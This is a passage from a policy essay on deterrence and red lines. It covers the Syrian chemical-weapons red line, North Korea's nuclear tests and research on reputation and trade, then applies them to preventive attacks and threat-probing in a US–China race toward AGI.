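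Ten days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to approve. Britain's Parliament had just voted against taking part, and Obama seemed likely to lose in Congress too. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea at once, and within a week it had agreed on a plan with the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared a stockpile of 1,300 tons, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Unveils Plan to Eliminate Assad’s Chemical Weapons* (2026). By January 2016 the convention's inspectors had confirmed that the declared weapons were gone.

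Obama's planned strike could hardly have removed 1,300 tons of chemicals. In his *Weekly Address* (2013), he partly credited the "credible threat" of force for the diplomatic opening. Harvey and Mitton go further and call the outcome a clear victory for coercive diplomacy. They wrote in 2016 that Assad was still complying with the deal, but he had kept or rebuilt part of the arsenal. Inspectors concluded that his air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah twice in 2017, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. After rebels overthrew Assad in 2024, the new government gave inspectors more access. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the inspectors suspect about 100 more, according to Associated Press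 (2026).

The effects of the failure to strike are harder to determine. Schneider and Lütkefend confirmed 336 chemical attacks during the war, attributed 98 per cent of them to Assad's forces and found that about 90 per cent came after August 2013. Most used chlorine, which Syria could easily keep buying because it has many civilian uses. In the spring of 2014 government helicopters dropped chlorine on towns in Hama province at least 43 times in three months, and no foreign government retaliated. Schneider and Lütkefend think the lack of retaliation confirmed to Assad that Obama had drawn the red line as a way to stay out of the war. They infer this from Assad's behaviour, since nobody has published a record of his reasoning.

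The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the change, because reporting was poor in the war's first years. After 2013 Assad used chemical weapons much more often, but mostly chlorine, which is less deadly than sarin. Medical workers counted 188 people killed directly by chlorine in the whole war, far fewer than sarin killed at Ghouta in one morning. Assad may have feared that using sarin would still provoke a strike, or he may have had less of it.

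On 4 April 2017, the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airbase. Schneider and Lütkefend know of no sarin attack since, but the chlorine attacks continued. First responders counted 19 during the government's offensive in Eastern Ghouta in early 2018. A chlorine attack on the town of Douma on 7 April killed at least 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France struck government sites a week later.

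Schneider and Lütkefend had found no new chemical attack by early 2019, and they therefore credit the two rounds of strikes with restoring deterrence. But Douma had surrendered the day after the gas attack, so Assad already had what he wanted there before the strikes that followed. In September 2019 American officials accused Syria of using chlorine again in May, but Trump did not order a strike. Assad may have learned more about which weapons would provoke a strike than about American resolve in general.

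### What other governments made of Syria

The Obama administration had itself argued that inaction would embolden others, and the White House's *Chemical Weapons Attack in Syria* named Iran and the Lebanese group Hizballah. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Syria, Iran and American Credibility* warned that Iran's leaders would soon see no danger of an American attack and no need to negotiate seriously. That prediction was wrong, since Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement that November. But sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to sign, so the agreement doesn't prove that Syria made no impression on its leaders.

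Critics also blamed Obama's restraint for Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014. According to an article in War on the Rocks, there is direct evidence that President Putin thought the restraint prudent and did not conclude that Obama was weak. But Putin had opposed the strike, so he had reason to praise the decision whatever he privately thought of it. A post on Duck of Minerva suggests that Russia could reasonably have decided that the United States cared little about Syria without expecting it to hold back elsewhere.

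### North Korea's first nuclear test

In 2003 President George W. Bush said the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. North Korea announced in 2005 that it had them, and on 3 October 2006 it said it would test one. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary on North Korean Nuclear Test* (2006), the White House expressed serious concern but also referred to "peaceful, diplomatic means".

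The next day the administration warned North Korea directly. The American envoy Christopher Hill said in a speech that North Korea could have a future or nuclear weapons but not both. Sanger and Yardley (2006) noted in *US Warns North Koreans about Nuclear Test* that he gave no hint of an economic or military response. The UN Security Council also issued a unanimous warning on 6 October. North Korea tested its bomb on 9 October, six days after announcing the plan, so the warnings do not seem to have delayed the test.

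Bush condemned the test that day and issued another warning. He said the United States would regard any transfer of nuclear weapons or material as a grave threat and hold North Korea fully accountable (White House, 2006). Gross (2006), in *North Korea Rolls the Dice and Conducts Missile Tests*, took this to imply a military response. But two days after the test Bush said he had "no intention of attacking", according to NBC News' *Bush calls North Korea's nuclear test a 'threat'*. A week later, according to the Associated Press' *Bush warns N. Korea*, he promised a "grave consequence" for a transfer but refused to say what it would be.

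The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, which soon returned to talks and shut down its main reactor in 2007. When the talks failed, it tested another nuclear device in 2009 and four more by 2017. The sanctions and negotiations may have bought some time, but the original warnings achieved very little.

American restraint in 2006 may have encouraged North Korea's later tests, but North Korea already had good reason to expect that restraint. An attack would still have endangered Seoul, as in 1994, and Hill had not threatened one. North Korea's leaders could have predicted the American response without considering any earlier unenforced warning. In public they said they needed nuclear weapons to guard against an American attack, a reason unrelated to American weakness.

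The new red line fared little better than the old one. Officials could argue over whether North Korea had crossed it by helping with the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, because that help had begun before Bush's statement and a reactor is not clearly a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The United States did not retaliate, and in 2008 it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep the talks going. A government that wants an agreement has a reason to interpret its own red line narrowly.

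North Korea did openly draw a lesson from American conduct elsewhere, but the lesson was about American promises rather than threats. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had given up his nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations. When American and allied aircraft began bombing his forces in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said the bargain had been a trick to disarm him.

### The case that leaders ignore the past

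Daryl Press argued in a 2005 book that leaders judge a threat by the other side's power and its interests in the dispute at hand. He studied records of how German leaders assessed Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials assessed the Soviet Union over Berlin and Cuba. Press found that they mostly discussed military strength and what was at stake when predicting what their opponents would do. If a reputation for backing down mattered, they should have cited their opponents' earlier retreats. Khrushchev let several deadlines over Berlin pass, for example, but Western officials did not dismiss his next threat on that account.

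Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from crises before the First World War, but gave a psychological reason. People tend to explain behaviour they dislike by a person's character and behaviour they welcome by the circumstances. A government welcomes an adversary's retreat, so it assumes that the adversary had no choice and may stand firm next time. When an adversary stands firm, the government attributes this to stubbornness. On this theory, the United States could gain a reputation for resolve by enforcing a limit on AI but would not gain one for weakness by failing to enforce it.

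Harvey and Mitton object that Press and Mercer were refuting an extreme theory that hardly any deterrence theorist believes, in which only past conduct counts. They also doubt that crises from the early 1900s or between two superpowers can show how Assad would judge the United States. A dispute between the United States and China over AI would be more like the cases Press studied than like Syria, so their second objection is weaker there.

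### What happened to states that backed down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that Press missed the effects of reputation by looking for them in what officials said during crises. Past conduct affects what others think a country's interests are, so an official who says that the enemy does not care enough to fight may be relying on an earlier retreat without mentioning it. Reputation should also matter most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start one. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister noted that Britain had given way over Suez and Rhodesia and expected it to do so again. Once the crisis had begun, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight.

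Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, which ranged from threats to wars. They gave a country a score for bad reputation if it had yielded without using force. The score was highest the following year and fell to zero over a decade. They compared how often other countries started disputes with it, allowing for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes it usually got into.

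| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, counting only challengers that had not been the winning opponent | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, and the new challenge is also over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% more likely |

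These are relative risks, and in any year one country seldom challenges another. If the chance were normally 1 in 500, doubling it would make it 1 in 250. A country may yield because of a weakness that isn't recorded in the data, and later challengers may respond to that weakness rather than to the yielding itself. But the result held when the researchers compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which rules out any constant weakness as the explanation.

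The study measured yielding in a dispute, which is not quite the same as failing to carry out a threat. Obama did not strike, but Assad gave up weapons, so it isn't obvious that the United States yielded.

The dispute among scholars has narrowed. The sceptic who wrote about Putin's reaction granted in a later War on the Rocks article that a state's record probably influences how possible adversaries see it, but still denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, reviewed several recent books and saw an important step towards agreement that reputation matters. They complained that researchers still know little about how the people judging a threat form their impressions, and study reputations for resolve at the expense of other kinds.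 Deterrence also needs a reputation for keeping promises, an issue North Korea raised over Libya.

### Whether the reputation belongs to the state or the leader

Danielle Lupton argued in a 2020 book that leaders have reputations of their own. She used survey experiments and studied how Soviet leaders saw Eisenhower and Kennedy. In her account, leaders build a reputation for resolve through what they say and do, especially early in office, and find it hard to change later.

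Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader does not erase a bad reputation. The risk of a challenge was statistically indistinguishable whether or not the leader who had yielded was still in power. The two findings are compatible if a rival judges a new leader by the country's record until it has seen the new leader act. Assad's behaviour in 2017 fits this. He used sarin within three months of Trump's inauguration, when he may still have expected the restraint Obama had shown. After the American strike, he apparently stopped using it.

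### What a rival could conclude about AI

No government has ever used force to impose a limit on another country's AI research, so a rival has no directly relevant record to go by. China could look at American conduct over Syria, North Korea and Iran, but all three were much weaker than the United States. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that such lessons would not carry over well. Countries that backed down over something other than territory did not face significantly more challenges over territory. The pattern was similar for disputes over who should govern a country, but it did not hold for disputes over government policy, perhaps because those are so varied. A dispute over AI research would probably count as a policy dispute.

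A president might first acquire a reputation on AI through decisions at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' domestic choices may shape how foreign governments see them as much as their foreign policy does. They cite a second-hand report that President Reagan's handling of a domestic dispute impressed Soviet officials. A president who stopped an American company's automated research, and accepted the anger of investors, would give China some reason to believe that the president's concern about the danger was sincere, but less reason to believe that the president would risk a war.

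A rival would get its first direct evidence of a government's resolve when it took a step that the government had warned against. If the government did not respond, how much the rival learned would depend on how serious the step was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the president is resolute, and that the president decides afresh after each step. A resolute president would respond to a minor step, such as building a data centre slightly above an agreed size, only 30 per cent of the time, and an irresolute one 5 per cent of the time. If the president does not respond, China's estimate falls only to 33 per cent. After four such steps without a response, it is down to 16 per cent. If the first step is instead a flagrant one that a resolute president would respond to 90 per cent of the time, a single failure to respond cuts the estimate to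 7 per cent.

China would also have to work out whether the United States had noticed the step it warned against. Everyone could see the victims at Ghouta, and instruments detected North Korea's test, but American intelligence might miss a laboratory's early moves towards automation. In that case, China could learn nothing about the president's resolve from the lack of a response, although it might reasonably expect to get away with the next step too. Similarly, the United States would not gain a reputation for enforcing its warning if it responded with sabotage that China never recognised. To avoid setting a precedent by accident, a president could tell China privately that the United States had seen the step and give a reason for not attacking over it. China might not believe the reason, but it could no longer assume that the step had gone unnoticed.

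## Which side has more to lose

Governments have no past attack on an AI project to learn from, so each has to judge the other's resolve mainly by what the other stands to lose. The side that would lose more by backing down should accept a higher risk of war, which makes its threats easier to believe. In a race to AGI, either side could have more to lose. The trailing state may fear having to obey its rival from then on, while the leading state may fear permanently losing its advantage.

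### The trailing state's fear of subordination

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995, Fearon gave two main reasons why they might fail: each government has an incentive to misrepresent its strength and resolve, and neither can be sure the other will keep its promises. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks superintelligence makes the second problem especially severe. A state with overwhelming power could break any earlier agreement, because no other country could punish it.

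Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 15 by going to war, whoever wins. The trailing state has a 45 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 30 to it and 40 to its rival. Both would rather split the prize evenly. Once the rival has superintelligence, the trailing state's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. Fighting is then worth −5 to the trailing state, so the rival can offer it nothing and expect it to accept. If the trailing state foresees this, it does better to fight now, even though an even split that lasted would leave both sides better off.

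But if each side would lose 60 in a war, fighting today is worth −15 to the trailing state, which would rather end up with nothing than fight. Nuclear weapons can therefore prevent the war without making the trailing state any less afraid of its rival's success.

Delaney puts the chance that a country alone with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50 per cent. A reader who had studied the question replied that it was below 10 per cent, because even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. In the earlier case where the rival's success and a war would each mean a loss of 1,000, a leader attacks if the chance of that loss from the rival's project is above 0.204. If the project has a 60 per cent chance of producing superintelligence, the leader would attack on Delaney's estimate, which makes the chance of the loss at least 0.30, but not on the reader's,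 which makes it no more than 0.06.

Delaney thinks other countries could accept a rival's superintelligence if its owner could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone. They would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. He suggests that better lie detection might help, or an AI that refused to help its own government subdue others. A foreign government would still have to check that nobody had retrained that AI or secretly built another one. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but the trailing state needs the guarantee before its rival finishes building the technology.

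The trailing state might also fear a loss less severe than subordination. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI in battle might be able to seize or hold marginal territory, even against a nuclear power. China might therefore fear losing any chance of taking Taiwan, and Taiwan might fear being taken if China were ahead. Either outcome would matter greatly to the government that lost, but losing the chance to take Taiwan would give China less reason to risk nuclear war than a threat to its own independence would.

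### Why the trailing state might copy instead

Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans build AGI first. This assumes that China's leaders expect to put the technology to better use than the Americans would. An attack would then damage the research that China hoped to copy, so Chinese intelligence would concentrate on stealing the results.

Fearon's chapter gives some support to this strategy. He suspects that AGI's main military benefit may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, which would require solving political and organisational problems as well as technical ones. China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing, so its leaders could reasonably believe they would do well in that contest even if they started later.

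A country that steals a model still needs computers to run it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch knew of, and China about 15 per cent. If both countries used the same share of their computing power for automated research, China could run only a fifth as many copies of a stolen model as the United States. The theft would keep China from being shut out of automated research, but China might still fall further behind.

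On the same figures, an open attack could go badly for China. If China destroyed a fifth of American capacity and the United States destroyed a fifth of China's in return, American capacity would fall to 60 and China's to 12, so the United States would still have five times as much. China would also have turned a commercial competitor into a wartime enemy, much as Japan did by attacking Pearl Harbor.

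A country that plans to be a fast follower has to recognise in time which AI designs to follow. Delaney notes in an essay for IAPS that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Their doubt makes a Chinese attack less likely for now. But if they are wrong, China could discover late that it has been working on the wrong designs, and its leaders might then have only a few weeks to decide whether they could still catch up.

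### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, leave aside whether AGI is technically near and ask what it would do to international stability. They identify four variables that shape the pressure to attack, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in *Import AI 430*:

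- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different forms of attack would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, counting excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict.

The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. It is weaker if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a trailing state can then expect to catch up. Burdette and Demelash also think leaders would have to believe that an attack would not escalate into a general war, which could cause the ruin they were trying to avoid. They recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that an attack would achieve less.

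They examined three ways this pressure might lead to war, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state seemed more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies that comparison to preventive attacks rather than preventive war. The probability it judges to be low is still that of war, which is little guide to whether states would try covert sabotage.

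The finding is awkward for MAIM, which relies on states being willing to attack before anyone has a monopoly. It would make the leading state's threats more believable than the trailing state's, and most believable once the AI that MAIM was supposed to prevent exists.

### Why a monopolist might attack

The four variables suggest why preserving a monopoly could be a stronger motive. Before anyone has AGI, a leader has to act on a forecast that many advisers will dispute. Once one country has it, AGI is clearly possible, and a competent rival will probably build it too. The monopolist may also be better able to attack, for example by using its AI to find weaknesses in the rival's networks, and to defend itself afterwards.

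The table puts invented numbers on this reasoning, using the earlier calculation with c = 2.

| | Trailing state, to prevent a monopoly | Leading state, to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss if it waits (q) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Size of the loss (L) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of the danger an attack removes (r) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of war (w) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss from war (W) | 1,000 | 600 |
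| Benefit of attacking | 90 | 108 |
| Expected cost of attacking | 102 | 62 |

The trailing state has five times as much to lose as the leading state, but it does not attack because the loss is uncertain and the attack might not work. The leading state attacks to avoid a smaller loss that it considers nearly certain.

A monopolist might also feel safe enough to wait. Suppose it thinks its head start will protect it even after the rival builds AGI, so the loss is 100 instead of 200. The benefit of attacking then falls to 54, less than the expected cost of 62. If it still estimates the loss at 200 but AGI gives it no protection in a war, W returns to 1,000, and the benefit of attacking (108) barely exceeds the expected cost (102).

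The longer the first country's advantage is likely to last, therefore, the more reason the trailing state has to attack beforehand and the less reason the monopolist has to attack afterwards. If the advantage is permanent, the monopolist has little reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash's comparison is most persuasive when a lead would be valuable but easily lost.

The United States faced a similar choice between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an online essay, says that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell favoured a strike before the Soviet Union could build its own, but that the extreme consequences deterred American leaders. Those leaders also believed they had time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

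This precedent is only limited evidence against the finding. The early American arsenal was small, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. An AGI monopolist might be able to delay its rival without killing anyone. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in those years, while China and the United States could each retaliate with theirs.

If the trailing state expects a monopolist to attack it later, it has more reason to attack first. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that waiting will lead to war anyway, the expected loss from attacking in the table falls from 102 to 52, well below the benefit of 90. A leading state could reduce this danger by promising not to use its monopoly to keep others from catching up, but Delaney thinks nobody could enforce such a promise.

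### A lead of only a few months

If progress continues at its present pace, a three-month lead gives either side little reason to fight. The trailing state will soon have what the leader has now, and may turn it into military power before the leader does. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes a warning that a gap of this length can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI in its operations. Mueller (2025) assumed that an economy and its armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. If so, a three-month monopoly would end before it was of much military use.

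Fully automated research could change this, because a three-month head start might then be worth years of progress at the old pace. A monopolist would also have only those three months to stop its rival, so it would have less time to negotiate or check its intelligence. The trailing state would have the same three months to act.

A small gap also makes it harder to tell who is ahead. CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it alone, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur together. Washington could believe that China had a better model hidden in a military laboratory, while Beijing believed that an American company was hiding one. Both would then fear what a trailing state fears, and neither would understand why the other was acting as if it were behind.

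### Why Russia might differ

Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but no realistic chance of winning the race to AGI. It could not easily copy the winner quickly either, because it has few advanced chips and little means of making more. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, Russia loses whether the winner is American or Chinese. Its leaders might therefore be more willing to attack than China's, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest.

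But Russia would gain less from delaying a rival. A Chinese attack that set American AI back by four months might put China ahead, while the same setback caused by Russia would mainly benefit China and leave Russia about as far behind as before. To avoid falling under anyone's control, Russia would have to hold back both the United States and China repeatedly, and China is its most important trading partner.

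A state's nuclear forces might make it secure enough to live with another country's superintelligence. If its leaders doubted that, they could try to protect those forces rather than attack data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Russia already has experience of this through the Soviet Perimeter system. Its response to AGI could make an accidental war more likely even if it never attacked an AI project.

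### Whether trade restrains an attacker

An attack on a major trading partner would probably end much of the trade, which adds to c, the direct cost of attacking. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues, most fully in a 2015 book, that the current volume of trade matters less than the trade leaders expect in future. Leaders of a country that depends on trade have a strong reason to keep the peace if they expect it to continue, but if they expect the other side to cut it off, they have a reason to fight before the damage is done.

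Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to a leader. If the leader expects it to last ten more years, losing it adds 10 to what the leader would lose by attacking. In the starting case, that raises the chance of disaster needed to justify an attack from 0.24 to 0.44. If the leader expects an embargo next year, the same trade adds only 1, and the threshold is 0.26. If the project and a war would both be ten times as bad, even ten years of trade raises the threshold only from 0.204 to 0.224. Trade may therefore do little to restrain a leader who believes national survival is at stake.

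Copeland's best-known example is Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which effectively stopped the sales when it froze Japanese assets that July. Japanese leaders could see their reserves running down, and they attacked in December. Japan depended heavily on American trade all year, but from July it had little reason to expect any.

Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in 2001 that economic ties prevent war by giving governments ways to show resolve without using force. Cutting off trade hurts the government that does it, so an opponent can learn from its willingness to do so. Two countries with no economic ties might have to move troops to send the same message. The researchers doubted that fear of losing trade was enough to prevent war, because a government that knows its opponent is afraid can demand more.

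The United States and China exchanged signals like these in 2025. In April, China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and some foreign car factories had to stop work. In October, it announced wider restrictions and President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but the two governments agreed on a truce within weeks. Each had learned how much economic damage the other would accept, but this is limited evidence of whether either would risk a nuclear war over AI, because the losses would be far larger.

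### The example of 1914

People who doubt that trade prevents war usually point to 1914. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. The British writer Norman Angell had recently argued in a bestselling book that even the winner would not profit from a war between such closely connected economies. Europe's great powers went to war anyway, and all of them suffered enormous losses.

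Copeland argues that German leaders in 1914 were pessimistic about future access to markets and raw materials, so extensive trade did not reassure them. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu pointed out in 2012 that the crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in a less integrated part of Europe, and drew in the more integrated powers through their alliances. The western powers had settled several earlier crises without fighting.

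These explanations may be enough to defend the theory, but they are only partly reassuring about AI. Germany's military leaders also feared that Russia would become too strong to defeat once it finished expanding its army around 1917, and they thought it better to fight sooner. A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence in a year or two would be making a similar judgement. Its allies could also draw it into a war over something other than AI, most obviously Taiwan.

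### What an attack would put at risk

American goods trade with China came to about $580 billion in 2024. America imported $439 billion of goods, equal to a little over 2 per cent of China's economy, and exported about $144 billion, equal to roughly 0.5 per cent of its own. Total trade fell by more than a quarter in 2025 under higher tariffs. These figures understate the damage from a sudden break, because a missing component can stop a whole factory.

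China mines about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 per cent. The United States would need some of these materials to replace the missiles and aircraft it used in a war with China. It could find other suppliers eventually, but probably not within the few months that an AI crisis might last.

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and China and the United States would both suffer if an attack on AI led to fighting there. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut the world's output by about 10 per cent in the first year. It estimated that output would fall by nearly 17 per cent in China and nearly 7 per cent in the United States. On this measure China has more to lose from a war, although American AI companies depend more heavily on Taiwan's best chips.

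The four largest American cloud and internet companies made capital investments of roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and their equipment. This figure mainly indicates how much the United States could lose if attacked, which makes an American government more anxious to avoid an attack. It does less to restrain China, although a crash in these companies' shares would spread because investors around the world own them.

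Russia has much less trade to lose. Its goods trade with the United States fell from about $36 billion in 2021 to roughly $3.5 billion in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. Russia still depends heavily on China, so it could be more reluctant to attack Chinese AI than American AI.

### Export controls and separate supply chains

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls may lengthen the American lead, but they give China less to lose by attacking. In late 2024, the United States told Taiwan's largest chipmaker to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. If the chipmaker's factories were destroyed, Chinese AI companies would lose fewer chips than they would have before that order, while American companies would lose their main supplier.

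By Copeland's reasoning, the controls could be more dangerous if China expected them to tighten steadily. But steady tightening is hard to expect, because American policy keeps changing. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed sales again that summer. Advanced chips are also much less vital to China's economy than oil was to Japan's in 1941, and China can still buy and sell most other goods abroad.

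Some economic separation could reduce the risk of an attack. A country that makes its own chips and rare-earth magnets has less reason to fear an embargo, and so less reason to fight before one begins. The risk may be highest while a country still depends on its rival but expects to be cut off. China is trying to get out of that position in chips, and the United States in rare earths.

Separation also leaves governments with fewer ways to show resolve short of force. A president who discovered that China had begun fully automated research could once have stopped chip sales, at some cost to American companies. If the sales have already stopped, the next warning may be a cyberattack or a military deployment. The president could still offer to resume sales if the research stopped, but China would have to believe that the sales would continue after the crisis.

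## Why a rival might test the threat, and how often threats hold

Neither government can be sure what the other would risk over AI. A rival that doubts a threat can learn more by taking a small step towards the forbidden project and watching the response. It will have made some progress if nothing happens, and it can stop before losing much if the response is sharp.

### Learning from silence

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its opponent is resolute. A resolute opponent would certainly attack the finished project, and an irresolute one never would. The rival gains 100 if it finishes unharmed and loses 150 if it is attacked. By the stopping condition given earlier, it should stop if it thinks the chance of attack is above 40 per cent, so here the threat holds.

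The rival could instead approach the line in small steps and, as in the earlier example of unanswered steps, lower its estimate each time nothing happens. Suppose a resolute opponent answers each step with a probability of 0.3, and an irresolute one never answers. A resolute opponent then lets a step pass seven times in ten. After n unanswered steps, the rival's estimate of the chance that its opponent is resolute is:

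0.7^n / (0.7^n + 1)

| Unanswered steps | Estimated chance that the opponent is resolute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 26% |

After three steps without an answer, the estimate is well below 40 per cent and the rival goes ahead. Probing has made the threat worth defying, because crossing the line at once would have meant an expected loss of 25, while taking three steps first gives an expected gain of 21. The second figure assumes that the rival gives up, losing 10, as soon as it gets an answer.

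The rival may still be wrong about its opponent, because even on these assumptions a resolute opponent would let three steps pass 34 per cent of the time. The error is worse if the rival has misunderstood how a resolute leader behaves. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, a leader attacks once the chance of disaster exceeds 24 per cent. If that chance begins at 17 per cent and each step adds two percentage points, the leader does nothing at 19, 21 and 23 per cent and attacks at 25. Resolute and irresolute leaders would both have let the first three steps pass, so the rival learned nothing from the lack of an attack and should have kept its estimate at 50 per cent instead of treating the delay as a sign of weakness.

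A leader who is waiting can reduce this danger by answering an early step with something short of an attack. In his essay for IAPS, Delaney suggests that China could use the early steps of the escalation ladder to show where its red lines are. Words alone might not be enough, because Americans could mistake a serious warning for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Responding early also has risks. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some evidence that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, when neither side knows how the other will interpret its actions.

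### Three ways to challenge a threat

In a 1974 book, Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied 11 cases of failed American deterrence, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis. They found three patterns. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008) explains these patterns by how committed the challenger thinks the defender is.

A challenger that sees only a weak commitment may take what it wants in a single move (a fait accompli) and leave the defender to decide whether to fight over it. A challenger that is unsure how firm the commitment is can try a limited probe, a small and reversible action meant to make the defender reveal it. China did this in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55. A challenger facing a firm commitment may try to wear it down with controlled pressure, as the Soviet Union did in 1948 when it cut the land routes to West Berlin, where geography gave it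 the advantage.

In nearly all 11 cases, deterrence failed gradually as challengers found ways around the threat. The United States and its allies had made clear that a Soviet attack on Berlin would bring a major military response, so instead of attacking, the Soviet Union blockaded the city, later threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes, and finally built the Berlin Wall. The threat deterred an attack on the city but not these other moves.

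George and Smoke also found that challengers nearly always convinced themselves beforehand that they could calculate and control the risks. They suggested that a threat may work better when a challenger cannot calculate the risk. Levy cites experiments in which people preferred known odds to unknown ones. This supports the deliberate ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, but a rival that can take a small step and reverse it has less uncertainty to fear. George and Smoke had little access to Communist governments' records, so they had to infer much of what those governments were thinking. They also chose cases in which deterrence had failed, so their study cannot show how often deterrence fails.

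### Seizing territory without warning

Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger trying to make gains by fait accompli and an adversary using red lines to prevent them. In a 2017 article he counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli since 1918, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory. His new book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to Sanctum Books. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports that the book finds large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but states still seize small areas and then try to avoid a war.

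These figures suggest that a government can lose something it had warned others not to take, without its opponent making a demand. They do not give a success rate for all challenges, because states presumably choose places they expect the owner not to fight for.

A rival could attempt a fait accompli in AI by automating its research in secret and announcing it only after it had results. The threatening government would then have to make the rival give up something it already had and could easily have copied. But small land grabs are relatively safe because the victim loses little. A government that thought its independence was at stake would have far more reason to fight, so Altman's record of land grabs probably makes an AI fait accompli look safer than it would be.

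A rival might try a limited probe, such as automating one research team for a month and stopping if the other government objected. It could also get around the wording of a threat. If the red line was fully automated research, the rival could have a person approve each experiment without reading it closely. If the red line was a limit on the size of a training run, the rival could split the work into smaller runs.

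### Small steps in AI development

Delaney expects a state in the lead to use salami tactics, making many small advances that are each too minor to fight over. The United States could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs, so that China never saw a sudden change that called for action. Automated research also has no clear starting date, and MIRI points out that developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. A model that was within the limit when a foreign government assessed it might therefore exceed the limit later without a new training run.

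Small steps protect a rival only if its opponent judges each step separately. A leader who asks whether the latest step is worth a war will probably always say no, but one who considers the total danger may eventually say yes, even though the last step was no bigger than the others. It may be easier to discuss the latest step with a cabinet or an ally, because people can see what has just changed. But if intelligence agencies can estimate the danger only to within ten percentage points, they will not detect an increase of two.

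Delaney offers NATO as a counterexample. It has no bright line for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft or drone, yet he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that intrusions would always go unpunished. The comparison is fair, but Russia still makes such intrusions, so ambiguity may limit how far a rival goes without stopping it from advancing.

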